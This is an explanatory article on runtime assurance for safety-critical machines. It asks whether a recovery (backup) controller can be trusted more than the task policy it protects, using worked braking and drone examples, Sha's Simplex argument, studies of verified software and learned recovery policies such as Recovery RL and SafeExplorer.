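# Can a recovery policy be trusted more than the policy it backs up?

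## What is a recovery policy, and what would it mean to trust it more?

A recovery policy is a controller that takes over a machine when danger is near and brings it back to safety. It works alongside a task policy, which does the machine's job but which nobody has shown to be safe. Engineers pair the two in aircraft, cars, walking robots and spacecraft, mostly where the task policy is too complicated to verify, as neural networks usually are.

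The task policy can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recovery system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on such designs, opens with this case.

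The arrangement helps only if the recovery policy, or backup, works when it is needed. But the backup is also a controller, with its own limits and possibly bugs, so anyone who distrusts the task policy needs a reason to trust the backup more.

A policy is a rule that turns the current state into an action. The state is the set of quantities that, together with future actions, determines what happens next. For a car heading straight at a wall, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. A safety violation occurs when the system enters a state that its designers have ruled out, such as a collision with the wall. In *Recovery RL*, a paper on robots that learn by trial and reward, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) label each state 1 if it violates a constraint and 0 if it does not. They also use the terms task policy and recovery policy. Other work calls the task policy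 the primary, advanced or complex controller, and the recovery policy the safety, backup or fallback controller.

### The four parts

Besides the two policies, the arrangement needs a monitor and a switch. The monitor tracks the machine's state and the task policy's next command to predict whether trouble will follow. The switch uses that prediction to determine which policy's command reaches the brakes or control surfaces, and when the task policy gets control back.

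Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that the task policy may stay in control only while the backup is certain to be able to recover the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same design, with a verified safe controller as the backup, for vehicles and robots that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots.

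Simplex belongs to a wider family of "safety filters". Some of these compute the permitted command closest to the task policy's own, and never switch to a backup (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*). The question of trust is plainest in a switching design, because the backup has sole control once it takes over.

### Safe, recoverable and viable states

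A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) straight towards a wall, and its recovery policy only brakes, at 8 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so this one needs 900/16 = 56.25 m. If the switch hands control to the recovery policy 50 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. The recovery policy brakes fully and without delay, as designed, but it gets control too late to stop the car.

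The car had not yet violated anything at 50 m, so a list of forbidden states is not enough to judge safety. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The designer needs a safe set, which is a set of states that includes no violations and within which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. A system can have many safe sets. For example, the states in which the car is stopped short of the wall form a safe set, though not a very useful one.

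The recoverable set is the safe set of one particular backup, meaning every state from which that backup keeps the system safe from then on. For the braking policy, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/16. While the car brakes, its distance to the wall and its remaining stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that has enough room to stop when it starts braking will not hit the wall.

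A viable state is one from which at least one policy, known or unknown, could keep the system safe. Suppose the tyres can actually deliver 10 m/s² and there is no room to swerve. A better braking policy could then stop the car from 30 m/s in 45 m. Being 50 m away at that speed is therefore a viable state, even though this car's backup cannot recover from it.

| Distance at 30 m/s | Backup braking at 8 m/s² | Best possible braking, 10 m/s² | Status |
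|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25 m or more | Stops in time | Stops in time | Recoverable and viable |
| 45 m up to 56.25 m | Hits the wall | Stops in time | Viable only |
| Under 45 m | Hits the wall | Hits the wall | Neither |

Every state in the recoverable set is viable, because a state is viable if at least one policy keeps the system safe starting there, and the backup is such a policy. But a viable state can lie outside the recoverable set, as the middle row shows. Hobbs and colleagues call the full set of viable states the viability kernel, and Wang and colleagues call it the maximal safe set.

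Designers rarely know the recoverable set exactly. Overestimating it is unsafe, and underestimating it makes the switch act early, as Jäger and colleagues note. In the example, if designers assume the brakes can deliver 10 m/s², the switch will hand over at 45 m and the car will hit the wall at about 13 m/s. If they assume only 6 m/s², the switch will hand over at 75 m, nearly 19 m sooner than necessary. Needless interventions make people lose patience with the system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

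### One control cycle

Controllers act in steps, say ten a second. At each step, the monitor takes the current state and the task policy's command, and uses a model of how the system responds to actions to compute the next state. If that state is in the recoverable set, the switch lets the command through. If not, it sends the backup's command.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 30 m/s and the task policy commands it to hold speed. One step later the car will be 57 m away and will need 56.25 m to stop, so the command passes. A command to accelerate at 2 m/s² would have failed, because the car would then be 56.99 m away at 30.2 m/s and would need 57.00 m to stop. Holding speed for a second step would put the car at 54 m, outside the recoverable set, so the switch hands control to the backup at 57 m and the car stops 0.75 m short of the wall. The state in which the backup takes control,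 here 57 m and 30 m/s, is called the handover state.

A monitor that checked only the current state would have raised no alarm until 54 m, when this backup could no longer help. Checking the next state also guarantees that a car that starts in the recoverable set stays there, because at every step either the task policy's command keeps it there or the backup's does. This holds for any task policy, however reckless.

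Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to determine whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can work out the set of recoverable states in advance, as with the formula above. Or the monitor can simulate the backup forward at every step until the simulated car reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. Simulation works better for complicated machines, but its forecasts grow more sensitive to noise as they get longer.

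The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for groups of robots in which the backup takes over if the worst possible action could make the state unrecoverable within one time step. The task policy returns only once the margin is several times larger, which stops control from switching rapidly between the two. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds that the switch must happen early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. In the example, a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 6 m, far more than the 0.75 m to spare.

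### Three things "trust it more" could mean

Comparing overall failure rates, the most obvious way to interpret "trusted more", can be badly misleading because a backup may take over only in situations where it fails. Suppose engineers test the braking policy at 30 m/s from distances spread evenly between 50 m and 550 m. It fails only below 56.25 m, which is 1.25% of the tests. If they then install it behind a switch that hands over between 50 m and 55 m, it fails every time.

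The relevant safety figure is how often the backup fails from the handover states it actually meets. Safety engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. A failure rate measured in a test programme also averages the chance of failure from each state, but the engineers choose how much weight each state gets. In service, the task policy and the switch determine those weights, so a new task policy can make a backup less reliable even if the backup itself hasn't changed.

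Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) counted failures this way in *SafeExplorer*. They trained a recovery policy for each of three simulated robots, using randomized starting positions. Each policy then took over whenever its robot, still learning to move, left a safe region that the designers had specified. For the robot called Ant, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate for another, HalfCheetah. The count includes only occasions when the backup took control, so it estimates failure on demand directly.

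The backup and the task policy also have to be compared from the same handover states. For example, a task policy might crash on one drive in a million if left alone, while a switch hands over on one drive in 10,000, including every drive that would have ended in a crash. From those handover states, the task policy would have crashed once in 100 times, so a backup that fails once in 50 handovers doubles the number of crashes. A backup with a seemingly high failure rate can also be a large improvement. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS a reliability of 98%. Whatever exactly that figure counts, it would be very poor for an aircraft's ordinary controls, but it is far better than no recovery when the pilot is unconscious in a dive.

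Trusting a backup more can also mean having better evidence about how often it fails, without any change to the backup itself. Two backups may have the same true failure rate, while one has passed 20 tests and the other 3,000. If neither has failed yet, then at the usual 95% confidence level the first could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, and the second about 0.1%. This assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the handover states the backup will meet in service. A proof can provide a different kind of evidence. If the model behind it is right, it covers every state in a set at once.

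Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as "justified confidence", based on evidence, that a system works as intended. By that definition, an excellent backup might not yet deserve reliance, because nobody has the evidence. The definition also separates justified trust from the trust people happen to feel. Test pilots rightly trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew its reliability figure, but their opinion of it also rose when its manoeuvre looked familiar.

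The case for a backup policy requires both a low failure rate from the states where it takes over and good evidence for that rate. A low overall failure rate in tests supports the case only if the tests resemble actual handovers.

### Two schools on how much to ask of the backup

Engineers disagree about whether the backup itself has to earn this trust. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought.

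In the traditional Simplex view, a machine whose task policy nobody can verify can still be certified if the backup, the monitor and the switching logic are rigorously verified. Adherents favour simple backups because these are easier to check. The guarantee depends on the verified parts, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the system stays safe only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly.

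The other school assumes nothing about the backup's safety. It takes suggested plans from the backup and relies on a stored trajectory that has passed a check. Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall, and the backup outputs a plan to brake fully from 77 m, where the car will be a tenth of a second later. A simulation shows the car stopping with 20.75 m to spare, so the system stores the plan and lets the task policy continue. If the backup's next plan would hit the wall, or if it produces no plan, the switch blocks the task policy's next command and runs the stored plan.

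Hobbs and colleagues hold that both approaches can yield formal guarantees. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) contains a theorem similar in spirit to the second approach. Under this theorem, safety holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will succeed. A poor backup then reduces performance but not safety. If the car's backup could brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 112.5 m to stop, and a monitor with the right figure would hand over control about twice as far from the wall.

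The first school therefore needs evidence about the backup's own behaviour, while the second needs evidence about the check on each plan and the machine's ability to carry out its stored plan. Both also depend on the model, because a safety filter is "only as good as the assumptions behind it" (Borquez and Fisac, 2026, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*). If the road is wet and the monitor still assumes a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the car will hit the wall whether it uses a verified braking policy or a stored braking plan.

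## Why would a simple, verified backup deserve more trust?

Engineers who follow the traditional Simplex approach trust the backup more than the task policy because they can check it thoroughly. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, an article in *IEEE Software*. Sha (2001) questioned a common belief that diversity makes software robust, so that several different programs for the same job are safer than one.

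### The argument from finite budgets

Sha starts from three postulates. First, other things being equal, a more complex program is harder to make reliable. Sha measures complexity by the number of cases someone must check to verify the program, not by the number of steps it takes to run. Second, additional effort removes bugs at a diminishing rate, because a team fixes the obvious ones quickly and then has to hunt for the last few. Third, budgets are finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program has to divide its effort among them.

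The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Sha's own, gives a formula that fits these postulates:

R = exp(−kCt/E)

R is the program's reliability, the chance that it runs for a time t without failing. C is its complexity, E is the effort put into it, and k is a scaling constant. For a mission of a given length, reliability depends only on the ratio C/E, so a program one-tenth as complex needs one-tenth of the effort to be equally reliable.

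Suppose kt = 1, the full program has complexity 1, and the team has 10 units of effort. If the team puts all 10 into one version, its reliability is exp(−0.1) = 0.905. If it writes three versions instead, each gets a third of the effort and has a reliability of R = exp(−0.3) = 0.741. With majority voting, the three-version system works whenever at least two versions do. Its reliability is then R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 0.833, which is lower than the single version's 0.905.

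Now suppose the team spends half its effort on the complex program and half on a backup one-tenth as complex. The complex program's reliability falls to exp(−0.2) = 0.819, but the backup's is exp(−0.02) = 0.980. If a check catches every failure of the complex program and passes the job to the backup, the system fails only when both fail. Its reliability is 1 − (0.181 × 0.020) = 0.996.

| How the team spends 10 units of effort | Reliability | Chance of failure |
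|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 0.833 | 16.7% |
| Two complex versions with a perfect check | 0.967 | 3.3% |
| One complex version and a simple backup with a perfect check | 0.996 | 0.36% |

The table includes two equally complex versions with a perfect check in order to separate two effects. Adding the check and a second version cuts the chance of failure from 9.5% to 3.3%, even though each version gets only half the effort. Making the second version simple cuts it by a further factor of nine.

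The 0.996 figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the check is perfect. In slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo reports that Sha himself considers such assumptions hard to meet in practice. If the check misses one in 20 of the complex program's failures, the system's chance of failure more than triples, to about 1.2%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from failures the check missed, so an even simpler backup would barely help.

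The case against voting is also weaker than the table suggests. In the formula, three versions with a vote do better than a single version once the single version would be more than about 95.6% reliable, although Foo says a single version does better "nearly all the time". With 30 units of effort, for example, one version reaches 0.967 and three versions with a vote reach 0.975. Safety-critical software ought to be well above 95.6%, and in that range the case against three versions has to depend on correlated failures. Even a small correlation removes much of the benefit of voting, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post that discusses Sha's article. The system with the simple backup is still more reliable than both, reaching 0.9996 with 30 units and the same two assumptions.

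None of these numbers was measured. Many other formulas would satisfy the postulates, and the main point, that a small program takes little effort to make reliable, doesn't depend on the exact shape of this one. Whether a backup can be small depends on the job. Sha separates what the system must do from what it would be nice for it to do, and the backup has to do only what is critical. The Illinois slides use power steering as an example. The driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, which a mechanical linkage can ensure, while steering with little force is a comfort.

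### A slow sort behind a fast one

Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. The critical requirement is to put the items in the right order, and the desirable one is to do it fast. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, is short and easy to verify but slow. On a million items it can take around a trillion steps, while a fast method needs about 20 million.

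In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha supposes that engineers have verified a bubble sort but cannot verify a faster program. They run the two in separate virtual machines, so a fault in the fast program cannot corrupt the bubble sort. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, this component checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails, or if the fast program overruns a timer, the bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place.

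The ban on changing items is essential. A check for order alone would accept a list that had lost half its items, so the bubble sort would not run. The 2009 blog post raises this problem with the simpler version of the example in Sha's article.

Sorting is an easy case because the system can check the answer before anyone uses it. A controller's output usually can't be checked this way because nobody knows the "correct" steering command at a given moment. Sha's solution instead checks the state the command would lead to, as the car's monitor did, so even a mistaken command can pass if the backup could still recover from that state.

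### A region the backup never leaves

To apply that test, engineers need to know the backup's recoverable set, or a smaller region inside it. In Sha's design, this recovery region is an ellipsoid entirely inside the safety limits. A small example shows why the backup is certain to keep the system inside this region.

A drone hovers in a corridor and must stay within 1 m of the centreline. Call its position p, in metres from the centreline, and its sideways velocity v, in metres per second. The backup gives the drone a sideways acceleration of −p − 2v, which pushes it back towards the centre and damps its motion. Now define a quantity V:

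V = 2p² + (p + v)²

While the backup is flying the drone, V changes at a rate of −2(p² + v²). This rate is negative unless the drone is at rest on the centreline, so V never increases. If V is 2 or less when the backup takes over, it stays at 2 or less. Since 2p² is part of V, 2p² also cannot exceed 2, so the drone never strays more than 1 m from the centreline.

V is a Lyapunov function for this backup, meaning that it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the backup is in control. The states with V ≤ 2 fill an ellipse on a graph of position against velocity. For machines with more quantities in their state, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid in more dimensions. According to Foo, Sha describes the safety limits as flat faces that enclose the permitted states, and uses an optimisation method to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside them. The method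 works for systems that engineers can approximate piece by piece with linear equations.

The limits have to include what the motors can do. Inside the ellipse V ≤ 2, the backup may command an acceleration of up to 3 m/s². If the drone can manage only 2 m/s², the region must shrink to V ≤ 0.89 for the proof to hold. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* builds sensor and actuator limits into the ellipsoid this way.

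Checking an ellipsoid takes very little computation, because the switch only has to calculate one number and compare it with a threshold. But the ellipsoid can leave out states from which the backup could recover. Suppose the drone is 0.8 m from the centreline and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s. V is then 2.97, so the switch treats the state as unrecoverable, but the backup would stop the drone less than 0.9 m from the centreline. The ellipsoid can leave out even more recoverable states when a machine's behaviour is far from linear, and Jäger and colleagues list fixed ellipsoids as a conservative choice for such systems that needs little computation. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports that other researchers have enlarged the region by computing which states the machine can reach.

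The backup's simplicity makes this proof possible. Someone can check the drone's Lyapunov function with a page of algebra because the backup is a one-line formula. If a large neural network flew the drone, there would be no such formula to differentiate. The proof also needs a precise model of the system, which engineers often lack in some industries, such as chemical processing. Foo notes that they might then have to map the recovery region by experiment, which would give the backup test evidence but no proof.

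### The Boeing 777

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, an airliner in which computers turn the pilots' movements into commands for the control surfaces. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Sha says the secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. He considers it simple because engineers understood it well and had little left to check. He says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can stabilise it.

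Boeing's own description is less like Simplex. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by one of the company's engineers, explains that the flight computers drop to secondary mode when failures, such as the loss of all airspeed and altitude data, leave them unable to support normal mode. Missing equipment or data triggers the switch, rather than a command that would put the aircraft in a state the backup couldn't recover from.

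Secondary mode also does less. *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists the autopilot, the protections against extreme manoeuvres and the damping of sideways swings among the functions that are lost or degraded. The elevator and rudder become more sensitive at some speeds. The pilots have to compensate for all this, so part of the complexity moves from the software to the crew. The aircraft can fly in this mode for a long time, but Bartley adds that it is not allowed to start a new flight in it.

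The same three computers calculate both modes. If all three fail, separate electronic units pass the pilots' commands straight to the control surfaces, in what Boeing calls direct mode.

The 777 therefore supports Sha's claim only in part. It shows that Boeing was willing to back up new control laws with older, simpler ones. But confidence in the older laws came from decades of service, not from a formal proof, and the example gives no evidence about a switch that checks the normal controller's commands.

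### What the proof leaves open

The drone could still hit a wall even though its proof is short and correct. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right for a safety argument to hold. A proof removes the backup's design from the trusted base, but several other things remain in it.

A verified backup can still fail if its specification, the statement of what it has to achieve, is wrong. Staying within 1 m of the centreline won't keep a drone safe if a cable hangs in the middle of the corridor. The backup can also fail if the model used in the proof is wrong. The proof assumes that the drone accelerates exactly as the backup commands, with no gusts and no damaged propeller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so a Simplex design made for the intact machine may no longer work.

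The code can be wrong even when the formula is right. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, the backup will drive the drone into the wall. Engineers can verify the code too, but it still runs on an operating system and a processor, and an operating system crash could stop both controllers at once. Sha and his collaborators proposed building the backup directly into a programmable chip so that it would not depend on the operating system.

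The drone's proof assumes that the backup updates its command continuously, but a real controller updates it at intervals. If this backup's interval is longer than one second, the corrections come so late that the drone's swings grow instead of shrinking. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses this by designing a separate set of backup settings for each update interval. Each set must return the system to its normal operating region by a deadline, without leaving the safe region on the way.

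Sha accepts most of this. He asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly under a stated list of possible faults. He also wants simplicity at every level, including a bare operating system and plain, well-established hardware. This follows from the budget argument, since engineers must check every extra feature in the trusted base.

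### How verified software has held up

Two studies of other kinds of software suggest how useful a proof is in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that let a group of computers act as one reliable service. The developers of all three had written proofs and checked every step by computer.

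Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

The bugs were serious. One server was written as if a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when it received only part of one. Two bugs in the verification tools could cause them to approve incorrect programs. One specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. Most of the faulty parts were a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

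The study covers only three research prototypes, and finding no protocol bugs in them does not prove that there are none. However, Fonseca and colleagues also looked at known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list reply about the study, objected that this is the wrong comparison, and that a team putting great effort into proof should be compared with one putting as much effort into another method, such as testing. This is Sha's third postulate again, and the study does not address it.

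For compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, the evidence is stronger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. A blog post, *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find a mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. It also lacked a type of bug that they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

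Together these results suggest that a machine-checked proof removes the errors it covers, and that the remaining bugs are concentrated where verified code interacts with anything outside it. For a recovery policy, that includes the physical world. A compiler's proof needs no assumptions about brakes or weather, so a good record for verified software is little evidence that the physical model behind a backup is right.

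### Verified doesn't have to mean hand-designed

Engineers wrote all the verified parts discussed so far by hand. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to describe a recovery region and then proved it correct. Their method starts from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that scores each state by the worst violation that would follow from it. States with a score of zero or below are safe. Finding exact scores takes far too much computation for machines with many state variables, so the network learns them.

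A learned score can be wrong, so they check it against two conditions:

- every state that the network scores at zero or below satisfies the safety limits;
- from every such state, one step of the backup leads to another state with a score of zero or below.

If both conditions hold everywhere, the backup can never leave the region. The drone's ellipse worked in much the same way, but V had to fall steadily. Here the score only has to stay at or below zero, and the region can take any shape the network can represent.

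Training alternates with searches for states that break a condition. The researchers' contribution is to search for whole regions of such states instead of single points, and to train the network on samples from them. When the search finds no more, an exact solver checks the entire state space. It can certify the network or return a counterexample, which goes back into training. If it can do neither, the network remains uncertified.

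The backup is a conventional linear controller with limits on its commands, which Clement and colleagues write as a fixed neural network so that the solver can handle it. They use data to learn the score and a neural model of how the machine moves under that backup. The solver therefore proves that the region is safe for the model. They extend the guarantee to the machine itself by assuming that the model is exact throughout the certified region. They suggest that a safety margin could absorb the model's errors, but the proof doesn't include one.

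To measure how cautious the certificates are, the researchers sampled 100,000 states and simulated the backup for 100 steps from each. The certified region contained 97% of the states from which the backup stayed safe for a simple pendulum, 70% for a robot arm with six state variables, and 45% for a pole balancing on a cart. A switch that used the cart's certificate would therefore intervene in many states from which the backup would still have stayed safe.

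They also tested the certificate on a one-tenth-scale race car. In simulation, the ordinary controller hit an obstacle in all five runs, and the backup on its own did so in four. When the certificate determined which controller to use, the car finished all five runs without a collision. Five clean runs are weak evidence, since they are compatible at the 95% confidence level with a collision rate as high as 45%. The proof doesn't fully explain them either. It treats the width of the corridor as constant, although obstacles narrow it. The car also braked whenever it was about to leave the certified region, and this braking was not part of the verified backup. The backup that crashed in four runs on its own was the same controller used in the proof, so those crashes are a warning that a proof applies only in the states and conditions it covers.

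### Would cheaper proofs make simplicity unnecessary?

Verified backups have always been simple partly because proofs take effort, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) still describes the backup as simple and verifiable. As proofs get easier, engineers can verify backups that do more. In the robot arm example, Clement and colleagues cut the average time to produce a certified region from over two hours to 29 minutes, and the region was also larger.

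The main networks are still small, with 64 artificial neurons in two layers, and the exact check is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But size alone did not determine how many rounds of training were needed to reach a certificate. Training took fewer rounds when the pendulum network was doubled in size.

Sha's framework already allows for verified programs that are not short. He distinguishes a program's original complexity from its residual complexity, the amount that engineers still have to check. If they have formally verified a program and can use it unchanged, he puts its residual complexity at zero. That gives a reliability of exp(0) = 1, meaning the program never fails, but the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found are a good reason not to take this literally. C makes more sense as a measure of whatever the proof leaves unchecked: the specification, the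 model, the tools, and the code that connects the program to its sensors and motors.

Making proofs easier to produce reduces this remainder only where engineers can state precisely what they want to prove. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a software vendor's blog post on a widely used protocol for distributed systems, argues that code is only as sound as its writers' assumptions, whether the writers are people or language models, and even when someone has verified the design. It adds that formal specifications are rarely complete. The vendor has a commercial interest in bugs that proofs miss, but its view matches what Fonseca and colleagues found.

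A complicated backup also tends to need a more complicated specification and model. A backup that only brakes needs a figure for how quickly the tyres can slow the car. One that swerves around obstacles needs a model of grip in a turn, assumptions about where other vehicles might go, and a definition of an acceptable escape route. A solver can check the backup against this specification and model, but people still have to judge whether they fit real road conditions.

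## How reliable are learned recovery policies when they are called?

Engineers can verify a backup policy only if they have a model precise enough to support a proof, and for some machines nobody has one. For example, a robot arm may have to pull one block out of a pile, guided only by a camera. Whether the pile topples depends on friction and on how the blocks lean against each other, and no engineer can describe the safe camera images with an ellipsoid. Engineers can train a backup for such a robot instead, but without a proof, their confidence in it has to come mainly from how often it works.

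### Why train a backup?

Shithil and Liu (2026) argue in *SEVI* that a recovery policy needs fewer demonstrations than the task policy because its goal is narrower and involves a smaller range of states and actions. In their experiment, a robot learns to plug in a USB connector. The task policy has to pick up the connector and line it up with the slot to within about 2 mm. The recovery policy only has to move the arm from a near-failure position to a safer one, where the task policy can carry on. They recorded 200 recovery demonstrations. The task policy started from only 50 demonstrations but then practised on the robot for three hours, so the two numbers don't test the argument directly.

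Engineers can also train the backup in a simulator or a controlled rig before the task policy does anything risky. Failures still happen there, but they do less damage. The simulated robot Ant fell 17,723 times while Daneshmand and colleagues trained its recovery policy. Later, while Ant learned its task, their method SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 43 compared with a standard learner that had no backup. Including the earlier falls lowers that factor to 2 for a single task-training run, or to 29 if the falls are spread across 40 runs that share the same backup.

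The strongest reason to learn a recovery policy is that learning can produce one where no other method can. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained one that works from camera images on a da Vinci surgical research robot, whose cable-driven arms are imprecise and easily damaged.

But an easier goal doesn't guarantee an easier job, because the backup has to start from states in which something has already gone wrong.

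### Recovery RL: a critic, a threshold and a second policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues set the pattern for much later work with Recovery RL in 2020. Their switch relies on a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (expected Q at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the state already violates a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The discount γ is below 1, so distant violations count for less. If the critic predicts with certainty that a violation will occur in k steps, Q is γᵏ. When the task policy proposes an action whose Q is above a threshold, the switch sends the recovery policy's action instead. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low Q.

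The discount and the threshold together determine how early the backup takes over. In one navigation task, γ was 0.65 and the threshold was 0.2. A collision that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.65³ ≈ 0.27, which triggers the backup. At four steps the score is 0.18, so the task policy keeps control. A higher γ triggers the backup earlier, but if γ is too high, the critic's scores no longer distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

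The critic and the recovery policy both start from recorded data that includes violations. The researchers produced the violations on purpose, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. For a task like the block example, they recorded 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation. The system still did well with 1,000 steps, but much worse with no recorded data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of completed tasks to violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on the surgical robot it was 3 times as high, over three runs. This is good evidence that the design is useful, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the backup fails, because it also rises when the robot completes more tasks.

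They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block task, it was in control for 95% to 98% of violations. The critic had detected the danger in those cases, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, although some warnings may have come too late for any backup to work. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations, so the critic was missing the danger. The researchers find the block-task result encouraging because a system that detects danger in advance could call a person instead of relying on the recovery policy.

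These percentages don't give the probability of failure on demand either. If a backup was in control during 98 violations, it would be far less reliable if it had taken over 100 times than if it had taken over 100,000 times. Recovery RL provides empirical evidence and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

### SEVI: handing over when the critic is unsure

A critic can be confidently wrong about states unlike those it learned from. Shithil and Liu therefore have theirs estimate how well its training data support each prediction, as well as the risk. For each state and action, the network outputs a predicted risk and three further numbers, α, β and ν, which give the uncertainty:

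uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν measures the strength of the evidence. If α = 2 and β = 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.9 when ν = 1 and 0.225 when ν = 4. In the USB task, the switch calls the backup if the uncertainty reaches 0.45 or the predicted risk reaches 0.65, so it would reject an action with ν = 1 even if the critic predicted a low risk.

The recovery policy is trained entirely offline, on recordings of people steering the robot out of near-failures by remote control. Training rewards it for reaching states that the critic rates as low-risk and keeps its actions close to the operators'. Shithil and Liu avoided trial and error on the real robot because it could break something when the robot was close to failure.

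Each method had three three-hour training sessions on the robot. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session and finished with a success rate of 83%. A system with a conventional critic averaged 35 unsafe events and reached 68%. SEVI averaged 32 events when its critic used only the predicted risk, so most of the reduction came from the uncertainty test. In two simulated tasks, SEVI had 30% and 13% fewer unsafe events than the system with the conventional critic.

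All these systems used the same recovery policy, so the experiment tests how they decide when to switch to it. With the same backup, a system can have half as many accidents if the backup takes over at better moments. The accident counts don't distinguish failed recoveries from dangers that the critic missed. The critic missed many, detecting only 57% of unsafe runs when the researchers added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables.

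One drawback of handing over when the critic is uncertain is that it sends the recovery policy into unfamiliar states, where its own 200 demonstrations may not help, especially if they cover the same situations as the critic's data. Shithil and Liu state that their system has no formal guarantee because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

### SafeExplorer: replaying the handovers

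Daneshmand and colleagues tested the recovery policies themselves on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Each recovery policy had been trained to return to a stable upright pose from random positions.

To test the recovery policies in use, the researchers recorded every state in which a robot left its safe region while learning its task. They then restarted the recovery policy from each of these states and counted how often it finished without a fall. They did this for the full SafeExplorer method and for a version without one component, the "outcome gate", using the same recovery policies in both.

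| Robot | Handovers, full method | Recovered | Handovers, no gate | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

The 8.7% failure rate given earlier for Ant is 100% minus the 91.3%, not a separate measurement. The corresponding rate for HalfCheetah is 0.21%.

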